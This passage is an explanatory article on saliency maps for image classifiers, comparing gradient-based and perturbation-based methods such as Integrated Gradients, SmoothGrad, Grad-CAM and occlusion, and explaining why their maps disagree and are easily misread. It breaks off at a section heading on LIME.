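# Saliency maps as explanations of image classifiers: why the methods disagree and how non-experts misread them

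## What a saliency map is and what it can say

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of a picture by its importance to one prediction of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "lighthouse" or "desert". People usually call a saliency map shown in colour a heatmap. The many methods for computing these maps often mark different pixels for the same picture, model and prediction.

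Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, illustrates this with three cut-outs of one lighthouse photograph. Each cut-out keeps only the 5% of the image that one method (Grad-CAM, XRAI or Integrated Gradients) ranks as most relevant to the class "lighthouse". In an earlier experiment with lighthouse photographs, *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) noticed informally that Grad-CAM tended to mark the lower part of lighthouses and sometimes marked other objects altogether. They describe the output of Integrated Gradients as sparse, fragmented and hard for people to interpret. XRAI starts from the same fragments but spreads them over connected patches of the image. Someone who sees only one of the cut-outs can't tell that another method would have kept other pixels.

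### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes them through a long series of simple calculations, arranged in layers, using settings learned in training. It outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. The network in the lighthouse experiment was trained on photographs from 365 classes, so it produced 365 scores.

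Scores can take any value, and a last step called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. For a class c with score S_c:

P_c = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k)

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives lighthouse a score of 2, windmill 1 and desert 0. The probabilities are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the windmill and desert scores each drop by 1, the probability of lighthouse rises to 84%, even though its score has not changed. A pixel can therefore be important for the probability of a class without being important for its score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early and influential paper on saliency maps, used scores for this reason.

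The layers come in two common designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, that records where its pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns, at a coarser resolution. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers repeatedly update each list with a weighted mix of information from all the patches, and a final layer then computes the class scores.

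Most of what researchers know about how people use saliency maps comes from studies of convolutional networks. In Müller's review, 42.6% of the studies used some version of ResNet, 20.6% used VGG and 13.2% used Inception, all of which are convolutional.

### Derivatives, attributions and two families of methods

Many methods start from the derivative of the lighthouse score with respect to a pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly. If the derivative is 0.3 and the pixel becomes brighter by 0.1, the score rises by about 0.03. If the derivative is −0.3, the score falls by about the same amount. These estimates hold only for small changes to this particular image, because a deep network's score is not a straight-line function of the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues describe the pixels with large derivatives as those that need to change least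 to affect the score most.

An attribution is the number a method assigns to a pixel or region as its share in the model's output or its influence on that output. These two quantities can rank pixels differently. Suppose a toy model scores a two-pixel image as 3a + 0.5b, where pixel a is nearly black (0.1) and pixel b is fully bright (1). The derivatives are 3 and 0.5, so a has much more influence. But compared with an all-black image, where both pixels are 0, a adds 0.3 to the score and b adds 0.5, so b has the larger share. Both rankings are correct. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* likewise distinguishes methods that report the effect of changing a pixel from methods that divide up the difference between the image's score and that of a baseline, a stand-in for "feature absent" such as a plain grey picture.

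Gradient-based methods pass derivatives backwards through the network, from the class score towards the pixels. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) explains that this takes only one or a few passes but requires access to the network's internal parameters. Perturbation-based methods alter parts of the image, for example by covering them with grey squares, and record how the output changes. They need no access to the internals, but they have to run the model many times. All three methods in the lighthouse figure rely on gradients, so even methods of the same family can disagree.

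### What people want from a map, and what it leaves out

Developers want to know whether a model gets the right answer for the right reason. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has its readers build two kinds of saliency map and use them to catch a model that doesn't. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, reports that makers of medical devices increasingly want to include explanations such as heatmaps. It assumes that these let doctors compare the reasoning behind an output with clinical judgement. Regulators need a way to assess the explanations themselves. Members of the public appear in the research mostly as test subjects. At least 61.8% of the studies in Müller's review recruited laypeople, while 8.8% recruited experts in the subject of the images and 5.9% recruited AI experts.

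A heatmap can't easily serve the doctor's purpose, because it shows locations, not reasoning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that knowing where a network "looks" does not tell anyone what it does with that part of the image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example. A model sorted three faces into age groups, and the map marked the eye region for all three. The researchers' own method, which adds sample images for the internal features behind a prediction, pointed to quite different evidence in that region: large irides and round eyes for the face in the group aged 3 to 7, and heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for the face in the group over 60.

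Their other example is a bird, the Northern Flicker. The map marked its head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe, and left open whether colour or shape had counted. Their finer analysis ranked a dotted texture, mostly on the bird's torso, above everything on the head. A person looking at the map alone could easily have told the wrong story about the eye. (Some caution is in order here too: labels such as "dots" and "red spot" are the researchers' own reading of the sample images.)

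A saliency map also applies to only one prediction. Researchers call this a local explanation, whereas a global explanation describes what a model has learned in general. A sensible-looking map for one image of a lighthouse doesn't show how the model classifies other lighthouses, let alone deserts. Conclusions about the model's general behavior require many maps and some reason to think the chosen images are typical.

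A saliency map also does not show whether the prediction is right. *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of an octopus on the sea floor that a network labelled "eel" with a probability of 70%. The map from SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, mostly highlights the animal, which is where a person would look too, even though the label is wrong. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph whose map for the class "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". The map that seems to explain the correct answer would therefore explain an absurd one equally well. She adds that maps often highlight edges whatever the class, so they could be identical across classes even for a model that is always wrong. Readers cannot see this problem when a paper prints a map only for the correct class.

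### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Müller's lighthouse figure has one more panel, which shows the areas that people treated as most relevant, measured by tracking their eyes. How closely a method's map matches that panel measures how reasonable the map looks to people. The closest match isn't necessarily the best explanation, because a classifier need not work the way people do.

An explanation is usually called plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*). That paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. Lago and colleagues call a pneumonia heatmap plausible when it marks the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. If the model actually relies on a hospital's label in the corner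 of the X-ray, such a map would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would mark the corner, and a developer would need that map even though it looks implausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that even a careful viewer cannot tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. On their view, the overlap between a map and the object that humans outlined (localisation), a familiar kind of evidence, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *EvalAttAI* (2023), a paper on evaluating attribution maps, likewise warns that an explanation that looks more reasonable to a person might misrepresent the features the model uses.

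A map can help people do their work without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example, which they admit is contrived, of a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its output.

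Plausibility is still useful. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) argues that clinicians need it to spot errors, because if the highlighted area makes no medical sense, the prediction may not either. That inference is fair only if the map is faithful, since otherwise the fault may lie in the map. *Saliency Maps* gives an example in which a network labelled a dog "greyhound" and Grad-CAM marked only the area around a book in front of it. The book may have affected the score, or the map may be misleading, and we can't tell which from the picture alone.

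Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be to the model. Rudin argues that any explanation matching the model completely would be the model itself, so every separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations are approximations and lose information, but they argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and that a method should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and type of input. Their view is more practical for anybody who already has a classifier to inspect, but it depends on tests that measure how faithful a method is.

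### How numbers become a picture

Converting attributions into the colours of a heatmap involves a choice at each step. Suppose four pixels have attributions of +4, −5, +1 and 0. If the software uses absolute values, the second pixel is the brightest, although it counts against the class. If it sets negative numbers to zero, as Grad-CAM does, the second pixel goes dark and the first is the brightest. A scale with one colour for positive values and another for negative values would show both. Simonyan and colleagues used absolute values and, because a colour pixel has three derivatives, kept only the largest. Abhishek and Kamath consider losing the sign a major drawback.

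Software then commonly scales the values of each map to run from 0 to 1 and gives the highest the strongest colour, often red, as in the figures of *RISE* (2018), a paper on a perturbation-based method. With such scaling, red means "highest in this image" rather than any fixed amount, so a map whose attributions are all tiny still has a red spot, and the reds of two heatmaps are not comparable. A single extreme value can also make the rest of the map hard to see. If one pixel has an attribution of 100 and all others lie below 5, the others fall in the bottom twentieth of the scale and the map looks almost blank. Clipping makes the hidden pattern visible by treating all values above a limit, which someone has to choose, as equal to that limit.

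Smoothing changes the shapes in a saliency map as well as the colours. For their cut-outs, Müller and colleagues averaged each value in the XRAI map with its neighbours. A Grad-CAM map starts as a coarse grid, only 7 × 7 cells for a standard ResNet with 224 × 224 input, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph. The soft, round outline of a typical Grad-CAM blob therefore comes largely from the enlargement.

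The 5% in the lighthouse experiment was also a choice. Müller and colleagues used it because larger cut-outs can make human and computed selections too similar to tell apart, and because people had ignored large parts of the image in several pictures. These are good reasons for an experiment, but they are unrelated to how much of the picture affected the classifier, so the cut-out would show 5% even if the score depended on half the image.

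Some studies lay the heatmap over the photograph, and others print the two side by side. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) criticised both ways of showing Grad-CAM heatmaps, because the overlay made the highlighted object hard to see and separate pictures made the viewer keep looking back and forth.

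## Maps computed from gradients

To compute a gradient-based map, the software runs the photograph through the network (the forward pass), then works back from one class score, applying the chain rule of calculus at each layer (the backward pass, or backpropagation). Training also uses backpropagation to adjust the network's settings. For a saliency map, the software keeps those settings fixed and computes one derivative of the class score for each number in the image.

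Several methods differ only in how they treat the ReLU (rectified linear unit) on the backward pass. Convolutional networks have ReLUs after most of their layers. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. On the backward pass, it lets a derivative through if its input was positive and blocks it if the input was negative, because a tiny change to a negative input leaves the output at zero.

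### The plain gradient

The simplest map shows the derivatives themselves. Simonyan and colleagues, who introduced it for deep convolutional networks, started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear model approximates it:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the derivative of S_c with respect to the image at I₀

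The map keeps each pixel's largest absolute derivative, and Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

These maps contain information about where an object is. In a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs, Simonyan and colleagues treated the top 5% of pixels by saliency as part of the object and the bottom 30% as background, then used a segmentation program to assign the rest by colour. The method got 46.4% of the test images wrong with five guesses per image. The winning entry got 29.9% wrong, but it was trained on marked object locations, while their network was trained only on class labels.

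A plain gradient map looks mostly like scattered dots, somewhat denser around the object. *Saliency Maps* compares its maps of a ramen bowl and an octopus to the afterimages people see after looking into the sun.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues suggested in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that the dots come from derivatives that fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually added a pattern of random noise to a photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal. Training rewards a network for correct labels, not for smooth derivatives, and in a network with ReLUs the derivatives jump whenever a change to the image switches a ReLU on or off.

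A made-up score for a single pixel shows how large the effect can be. Let S = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x), where x is the pixel's brightness from 0 to 1. The second term changes the score by at most 0.01, so the score follows the brightness almost exactly. But the derivative is 1 + 10 × cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11, and a change in brightness of about 0.003 takes it from one extreme to the other. Neighbouring pixels that matter equally could therefore look bright or dark in the map more or less at random.

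Smilkov and colleagues also noted that the network may really rely on scattered pixels, in which case the dots are accurate and a cleaner map would be less faithful to the network.

Plain gradients can also miss a feature when the score saturates, meaning that it has stopped rising as the feature increases, although the feature is still essential to it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the map would leave the feature dark, even though removing it by setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

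### Gradient times input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, noticed that maps improved visibly when they multiplied each derivative by the value of its pixel:

A_i = x_i × ∂S_c/∂x_i

Multiplying each of a pixel's three colour values by its gradient and adding the results estimates how much of the score would disappear if the pixel went to zero. For a purely linear score, such as the two-pixel toy model 3a + 0.5b, the estimate exactly equals each pixel's share of the score.

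Multiplying the gradient by the input image gives sharper and simpler maps than the gradient alone. Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of that sharpness comes from the photograph. A border between black and white in the photograph produces a border in the map even if the derivatives on both sides are the same. A viewer may then think the network relied on an outline that the multiplication produced.

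The multiplication also gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value is zero. If the software codes black as 0, a black ball on a white background scores zero, however much the network relies on it. Many networks instead receive images from which the software has subtracted an average colour, so zero stands for that average and greyish pixels disappear from the map. Saturation remains a problem too, since a derivative of zero also gives a product of zero.

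### SmoothGrad

If the dots come from fluctuations over tiny distances, averaging over nearby images should remove them. That is the idea of SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues define as

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × sum of M_c(x + noise_k), for k = 1 to n

Here M_c is the plain gradient map for class c, and each noise_k is a new set of random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The software makes n noisy copies of the photograph, computes a gradient map for each and averages the maps. For the made-up score above, the gradient averaged over many nearby brightness values is close to 1, which describes the pixel's effect far better than −9 or 11.

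Whoever computes the map has to choose σ and n. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, or about 25 to 51 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, though the best σ varies from image to image. They found that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. The map takes roughly n times as much computation as a plain gradient.

SmoothGrad maps are still grainy, but the dots cluster on recognisable parts. In the ramen photograph from *Saliency Maps*, SmoothGrad highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, with the largest improvement where the object had a uniform background. They judged the maps by eye because no one knew the correct ones, so the comparison shows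 only that SmoothGrad maps look better. They also found that training the network on noisy images made its maps cleaner still, but those maps explain a different network from the original.

Researchers disagree about what SmoothGrad's averaging does mathematically. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the average into a series made up of the plain gradient and terms with higher derivatives, which describe how the gradient curves. They concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, show instead that the average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, whose output is the original model's average output over noisy copies of the image.

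The two results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Averaging any curved function over neighbouring points brings in its curvature. For example, the average of x² at the points x − h and x + h is x² + h². The extra terms are the effect of smoothing, written out as a series. Sarpong and Commey's description is more useful to a reader of maps because it makes clear that a SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier. Their description holds only if the software averages the derivatives with their signs. Some versions average absolute values instead, so that derivatives of +5 and −5 give 5 rather than 0, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

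The noise that SmoothGrad adds to the image can also add grain to the map. A white pixel already has the highest possible value, so about half of its noisy copies are brighter than any real pixel can be. *AdaptGrad* (2024), which proposes a correction, traces part of the remaining grain in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values. It measures this part by the probability that a noisy value falls outside the valid range, and reports probabilities as high as 12.62%.

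### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that when a map looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model or the method is at fault. They therefore listed properties that any good method should have and looked for a method that had them. One property is sensitivity, which requires that if the image and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients lack this property because of saturation. Another is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with the same output for every possible image get the same attributions.

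Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the image x with a baseline x′. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image and accumulates the derivatives on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

F is the network's output for the class, which Sundararajan and colleagues take to be a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability. With a black baseline, the intermediate images are darker copies of the photograph. The software computes the gradient for each image, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient computations at 20 to 300. Gradient times input amounts to the crudest version of this method, with a baseline of zero and a single gradient computed at the photograph itself.

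In the saturated example, the derivative of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 1 for the first half of the path from x = 0 to x = 2 and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1, equal to the rise in the output.

This agreement holds in general, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness:

sum of all IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

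If a network gives the class "lighthouse" a probability of 0.91 for the photograph and 0.01 for a black image, the attributions of all the pixels add up to 0.90. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Each small step along the line from the black image to the photograph changes the output by the sum of each pixel's derivative times its change in value, and these changes add up to the total difference. Completeness also lets users check the computation. If the attributions add up to 0.70 instead of 0.90, the software took too few steps.

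Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the pixels. A curved path between the same two images would give the same total with different shares for the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the simplest path and the only one that always treats interchangeable pixels alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other mathematicians found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' claims of uniqueness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer four new sets of properties, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a certain class of methods. The mathematical case for the method is therefore fairly strong, but it assumes the baseline has already been chosen.

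Integrated Gradients maps are nearly as speckled as plain gradients, but the multiplication makes more of the photograph's detail visible. Part of the speckle comes from the path. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted a network's output along the line from black to a photograph. The output rose sharply while the image was still very dark and then barely changed, so most of the attribution came from dark copies. Few training photographs look like that, and the network's derivatives there may have little to do with how it treats ordinary pictures. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) also attributes noise to the straight path, which changes all pixels at the same rate. Its method reveals the least important pixels first and produces less noise around a flower pot, but according to Sarpong and Commey, it no longer treats interchangeable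 pixels equally. They say the original, straight-line version is still the most widely used method of its kind.

### The choice of baseline

For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a black image as the natural baseline. Classifiers usually give this image a probability near zero for any given class, so the attributions add up to nearly the whole output and a reader can mostly ignore the baseline.

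With a black baseline, a black pixel has an attribution of exactly zero because the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, which is zero for that pixel whatever the derivatives are. Sturmfels and colleagues show a photograph of a killer whale that the network classified correctly with high confidence. The black parts of the whale stay dark in the map, so someone who did not know the formula would conclude that the network ignored most of the animal.

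Changing the baseline colour only changes which pixels get zero attribution. Suppose that a black, a dark grey and a white pixel have brightness values of 0, 0.1 and 1, and that the average derivative is 2 for each of them with either baseline. With a black baseline, the attributions are 0, 0.2 and 2. With a white baseline, they are −2, −1.8 and 0. The white pixel goes from most important to irrelevant, and the black one now counts strongly against the class. Sturmfels and colleagues built an interactive figure in which readers choose the baseline colour, and the parts of the object in that colour disappear from the map.

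The formula is right to give an absent feature no credit, but black does not mean "absent" in a photograph of a whale. Sturmfels and colleagues make the same point with a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient has a reading of zero, which would be fatal, a baseline of zeros gives blood sugar no importance.

They went through four alternatives for images:

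- The maximum-distance baseline takes, for every pixel, the permitted value farthest from the actual one. No pixel can match its baseline, but the baseline is now a kind of negative of the photograph and contains a lot of information about it, so it hardly represents missing information.
- A blurred copy of the photograph fits the intuition that something is missing. It favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring. The middle of a large black patch stays black, so the whale's back would probably remain dark.
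- An image of uniform random noise has no preferred colour. By chance, some of its pixels will be close to the real ones, and those pixels get too little importance.
- Gaussian noise centred on the photograph has the same weakness. With more and more noise, cut off at the limits of the valid range, it turns into the uniform version.

Averaging the maps from many random baselines removes the gaps that a single baseline leaves by chance. The baselines can be noise or other photographs. Expected gradients computes this average efficiently by picking a random baseline and a random point on the path each time. When the baselines are the photograph plus Gaussian noise, the method is similar to SmoothGrad. Both average gradients at noisy copies of the image, but expected gradients also multiplies each gradient by the noise.

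Sturmfels and colleagues don't present averaging over baselines as a solution. Users must still choose which distribution to draw the baselines from, and the paper describes the numerical comparison of baselines as an unsolved problem. An Integrated Gradients map shows each pixel's contribution relative to a baseline, so readers can't interpret the map properly without knowing which baseline was used.

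### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Another group of methods changes the backward pass. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used deconvolution, which runs a network's layers in reverse, to reconstruct the image patterns that excite its feature maps. Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is almost the same as computing a gradient, except in how it handles each ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass. Deconvolution blocks it where the signal itself is negative, regardless of the input on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, blocks the signal in both cases.

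The following made-up values show the difference for four ReLUs.

| | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 | ReLU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving on the backward pass | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Signal passed on by the plain gradient | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Signal passed on by deconvolution | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal passed on by guided backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

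Guided backpropagation produces clean, detailed maps that look like pencil drawings of the photograph. This is because filters in the early layers of a trained convolutional network typically respond to edges, stripes and patches of colour. In guided backpropagation, a signal reaches the pixels only through filters that responded to the image, and only with a positive sign, so each of these filters adds a copy of its pattern where it responded. The copies from edge filters add up to outlines. In the plain gradient, positive and negative copies overlap and partly cancel, which leaves speckle.

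The same mechanism suggests why the drawing is a poor explanation. Starting the backward pass from a different class changes how strong the copies are but not where the filters responded. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which deconvolution, guided backpropagation and plain gradients all tended to give maps that hardly depended on the class. In the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps, but it often failed on images with a uniform background and was the worst at separating two objects in one picture. In later tests, its maps looked much the same even when the network's settings were random.

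Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also lose negative signals, and Abhishek and Kamath note that both can fail to show parts of the image that count against the class. In the table, only the plain gradient kept the −0.6 at the third ReLU, which was real evidence about the score. Deconvolution is now mostly of historical interest. Guided backpropagation is used mainly as part of other methods, and the crispness of its images is not by itself a reason to trust them.

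### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015. It starts with the class score, treats it as an amount of "relevance" and hands it back from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. Each unit in the network divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the version known as the epsilon rule, unit i receives

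R_i = sum over j of [z_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j))] × R_j

Here z_ij is the output of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j, z_j is the sum of all such contributions to j, and ε is a small positive number. Suppose unit j has a relevance of 6 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1. With ε close to zero, the inputs receive 4.5 and 1.5. If the contributions are 3 and −1, the inputs receive 9 and −3, which again add up to 6.

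The ε is needed when contributions nearly cancel. With 3 and −2.99, the sum is only 0.01, and without ε the two inputs would receive 1,800 and −1,794. An ε of 0.1 reduces these to about 164 and −163, but they now add up to roughly 0.5, so most of the original 6 is lost.

Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in a network with ReLUs, the epsilon rule becomes gradient times input as ε approaches zero, even though the procedure looks quite unlike taking a derivative. The calculation must include each unit's bias, a constant that the unit adds to its inputs. Without ε, a unit divides by its own output when it passes relevance down, but the relevance it received was proportional to that output, so the two cancel. Each pixel is left with its value times the derivative, which is the product of the weights along each route through the active ReLUs, summed over all routes. In this case the map also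 has the weaknesses of gradient times input, including the invisible zeros.

Other relevance propagation rules produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey describe a gamma rule, which boosts positive contributions and which practitioners use for the upper layers of deep classifiers. Readers therefore can't tell which map they are looking at if a paper reports "relevance propagation" without naming its rules. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. This objection can't apply where the method equals gradient times input, because derivatives depend only on the function a network computes, but it is a fair warning about the other rules.

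Shrikumar and colleagues preferred a related method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's output with its output for a reference image. They were concerned that a ReLU with an output of zero passes back a gradient of zero, even when the fact that it stayed off is informative. Relevance propagation is still used, and Concept Relevance Propagation, which produced the face and bird examples, builds on it.

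### Grad-CAM

All the methods so far follow the signal down to individual pixels. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, usually stops at the last convolutional layer. The feature maps there respond to complex patterns, such as a wheel or a snout, and still record roughly where in the image each pattern occurs. *Saliency Maps* gives the procedure. The software computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map and averages the derivatives over each feature map to get one weight:

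α_k = (1/Z) × sum over all cells (u, v) of ∂S_c/∂A_k(u, v)

A_k is the k-th feature map and Z is its number of cells. The software then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L(u, v) = ReLU(sum over k of α_k × A_k(u, v))

Finally it enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

Suppose two feature maps have four cells each, and only one cell in each map is nonzero. The first map has a 4 in the top left cell and a weight of 0.5. The second has a 6 in the bottom right cell and a weight of −0.5, because its pattern counts against the class. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −3 in the bottom right. The ReLU sets the −3 to zero, so the heatmap omits the strongest evidence in the image, which counted against the class.

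The soft blobs come from enlarging this coarse grid. Each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, so a blob can't separate a dog's eye from its ear if both lie in the same cell. A blob's smooth edge also comes from the enlargement and isn't an estimate of the object's outline.

Averaging the derivatives over each feature map loses information only if they vary across the map. Many networks, including ResNets, average each feature map into a single number just before they compute the scores. Every cell within a map then has the same influence on the score, so the derivatives are equal and Rebuffi and colleagues could treat Grad-CAM as a simple weighted sum. (An older method, CAM, works only for networks with this design, and Grad-CAM extended it to others.) In earlier layers the derivatives differ from place to place. If they are +1 in the left half of a feature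 map and −1 in the right half, their average is zero and the feature map drops out, although both halves matter. Rebuffi and colleagues give this as the reason Grad-CAM produces meaningless heatmaps at some earlier layers, which would otherwise be attractive for their finer grid.

Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail to Grad-CAM's blobs by multiplying the enlarged heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, so the detail shows only inside the blobs. The result looks precise, but only the blobs depend on the class, and Abhishek and Kamath note that the method inherits the losses of guided backpropagation. Among the later variants they review, Grad-CAM++ better handles several objects of the same class in one image, and Score-CAM replaces the gradient-based weights with scores from additional runs of the model. The original Grad-CAM is still a standard choice for convolutional networks, no doubt partly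 because its blobs are easy to look at.

### What changes for vision transformers

Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need only the derivatives of a score with respect to the pixels, so they work on vision transformers without modification, but methods that depend on the internal design of a convolutional network must be adapted.

Grad-CAM needs a grid of feature maps, but a transformer has a list of numbers for each patch. The lists can be arranged in a grid to match the positions of their patches in the image. A transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels divides a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid, and the numbers at the same position in every list form one feature map. Many vision transformers compute the class scores from an extra list, the class token, which collects information from the patches. After the last exchange of information, the patches' own lists no longer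 affect the score, so the derivatives of the score with respect to them are all zero. In these models, Grad-CAM has to use the lists from before that exchange.

Transformers also offer something new to display. In each layer, attention weights determine how much every patch, and the class token, draws from each of the others. It is tempting to show the class token's weights in the last layer as a heatmap, but by then the patches have already mixed. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020 for language models, follows the mixing through all layers. For each layer it averages the parallel sets of attention weights into one table A, and mixes in the identity table I to account for the part of each list that the layer carries over unchanged:

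Â = ½A + ½I

It then multiplies these tables together, from the last layer to the first, and reads off the row for the class token.

Suppose a transformer has two layers and two patches. In the first layer, the class token attends only to itself, while patch 2 directs 80% of its attention to patch 1 and 20% to itself. In the second layer, the class token attends only to patch 2. The second layer's weights alone would give patch 1 a value of zero. Rollout gives patch 2 a value of 0.3 and patch 1 a value of 0.2, because some of the information the class token received from patch 2 came from patch 1.

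Rollout is seriously limited as an explanation of a classification because it doesn't use a class score, so it produces the same map for "dog" as for "cat". It also treats all attention as positive and ignores what the network does with the information it moves.

Relevance propagation can make these maps depend on the class, but its standard rules assume fixed weights between units. In an attention layer the weights depend on the image, so the rules must divide relevance between the weights and the values they multiply. Chefer, Gur and Wolf worked out such rules in 2021. Their method multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight, keeps the positive products and combines the layers much as rollout does. The maps differ between classes, but they are only as fine as the patches and, like Grad-CAM maps, leave out evidence against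 a class.

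## Maps computed by altering the image

Perturbation-based methods test the effect of a large change to the image, such as hiding a dog's face, whereas a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel.

To compare the methods, suppose that only two regions of a lighthouse photograph affect the classifier's output, the tower and the lamp on top of it. The probability of "lighthouse" is 0.9 with both visible, 0.5 with only the tower, 0.3 with only the lamp and 0.1 with neither.

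### Occlusion with a sliding patch

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network recognised objects themselves or relied on the surroundings. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. The attribution of position i is the drop in probability:

A_i = f(x) − f(x with the patch centred on i)

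A negative value means the probability rose, so whatever the patch covered had counted against the class. In the lighthouse photograph, covering the tower lowers the probability by 0.6, and covering the lamp lowers it by 0.4.

One of their photographs shows a pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most strongly activated feature map responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network is therefore a poor guide to which parts of an image affect its classification.

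Covering regions one at a time does not measure their combined effect. The attributions of the tower and the lamp add up to 1.0, although hiding both lowers the probability by only 0.8. The values can also be far too small. If a network can recognise a dog from either eye, covering one eye does not change the probability, and the map leaves both eyes dark.

### LIME

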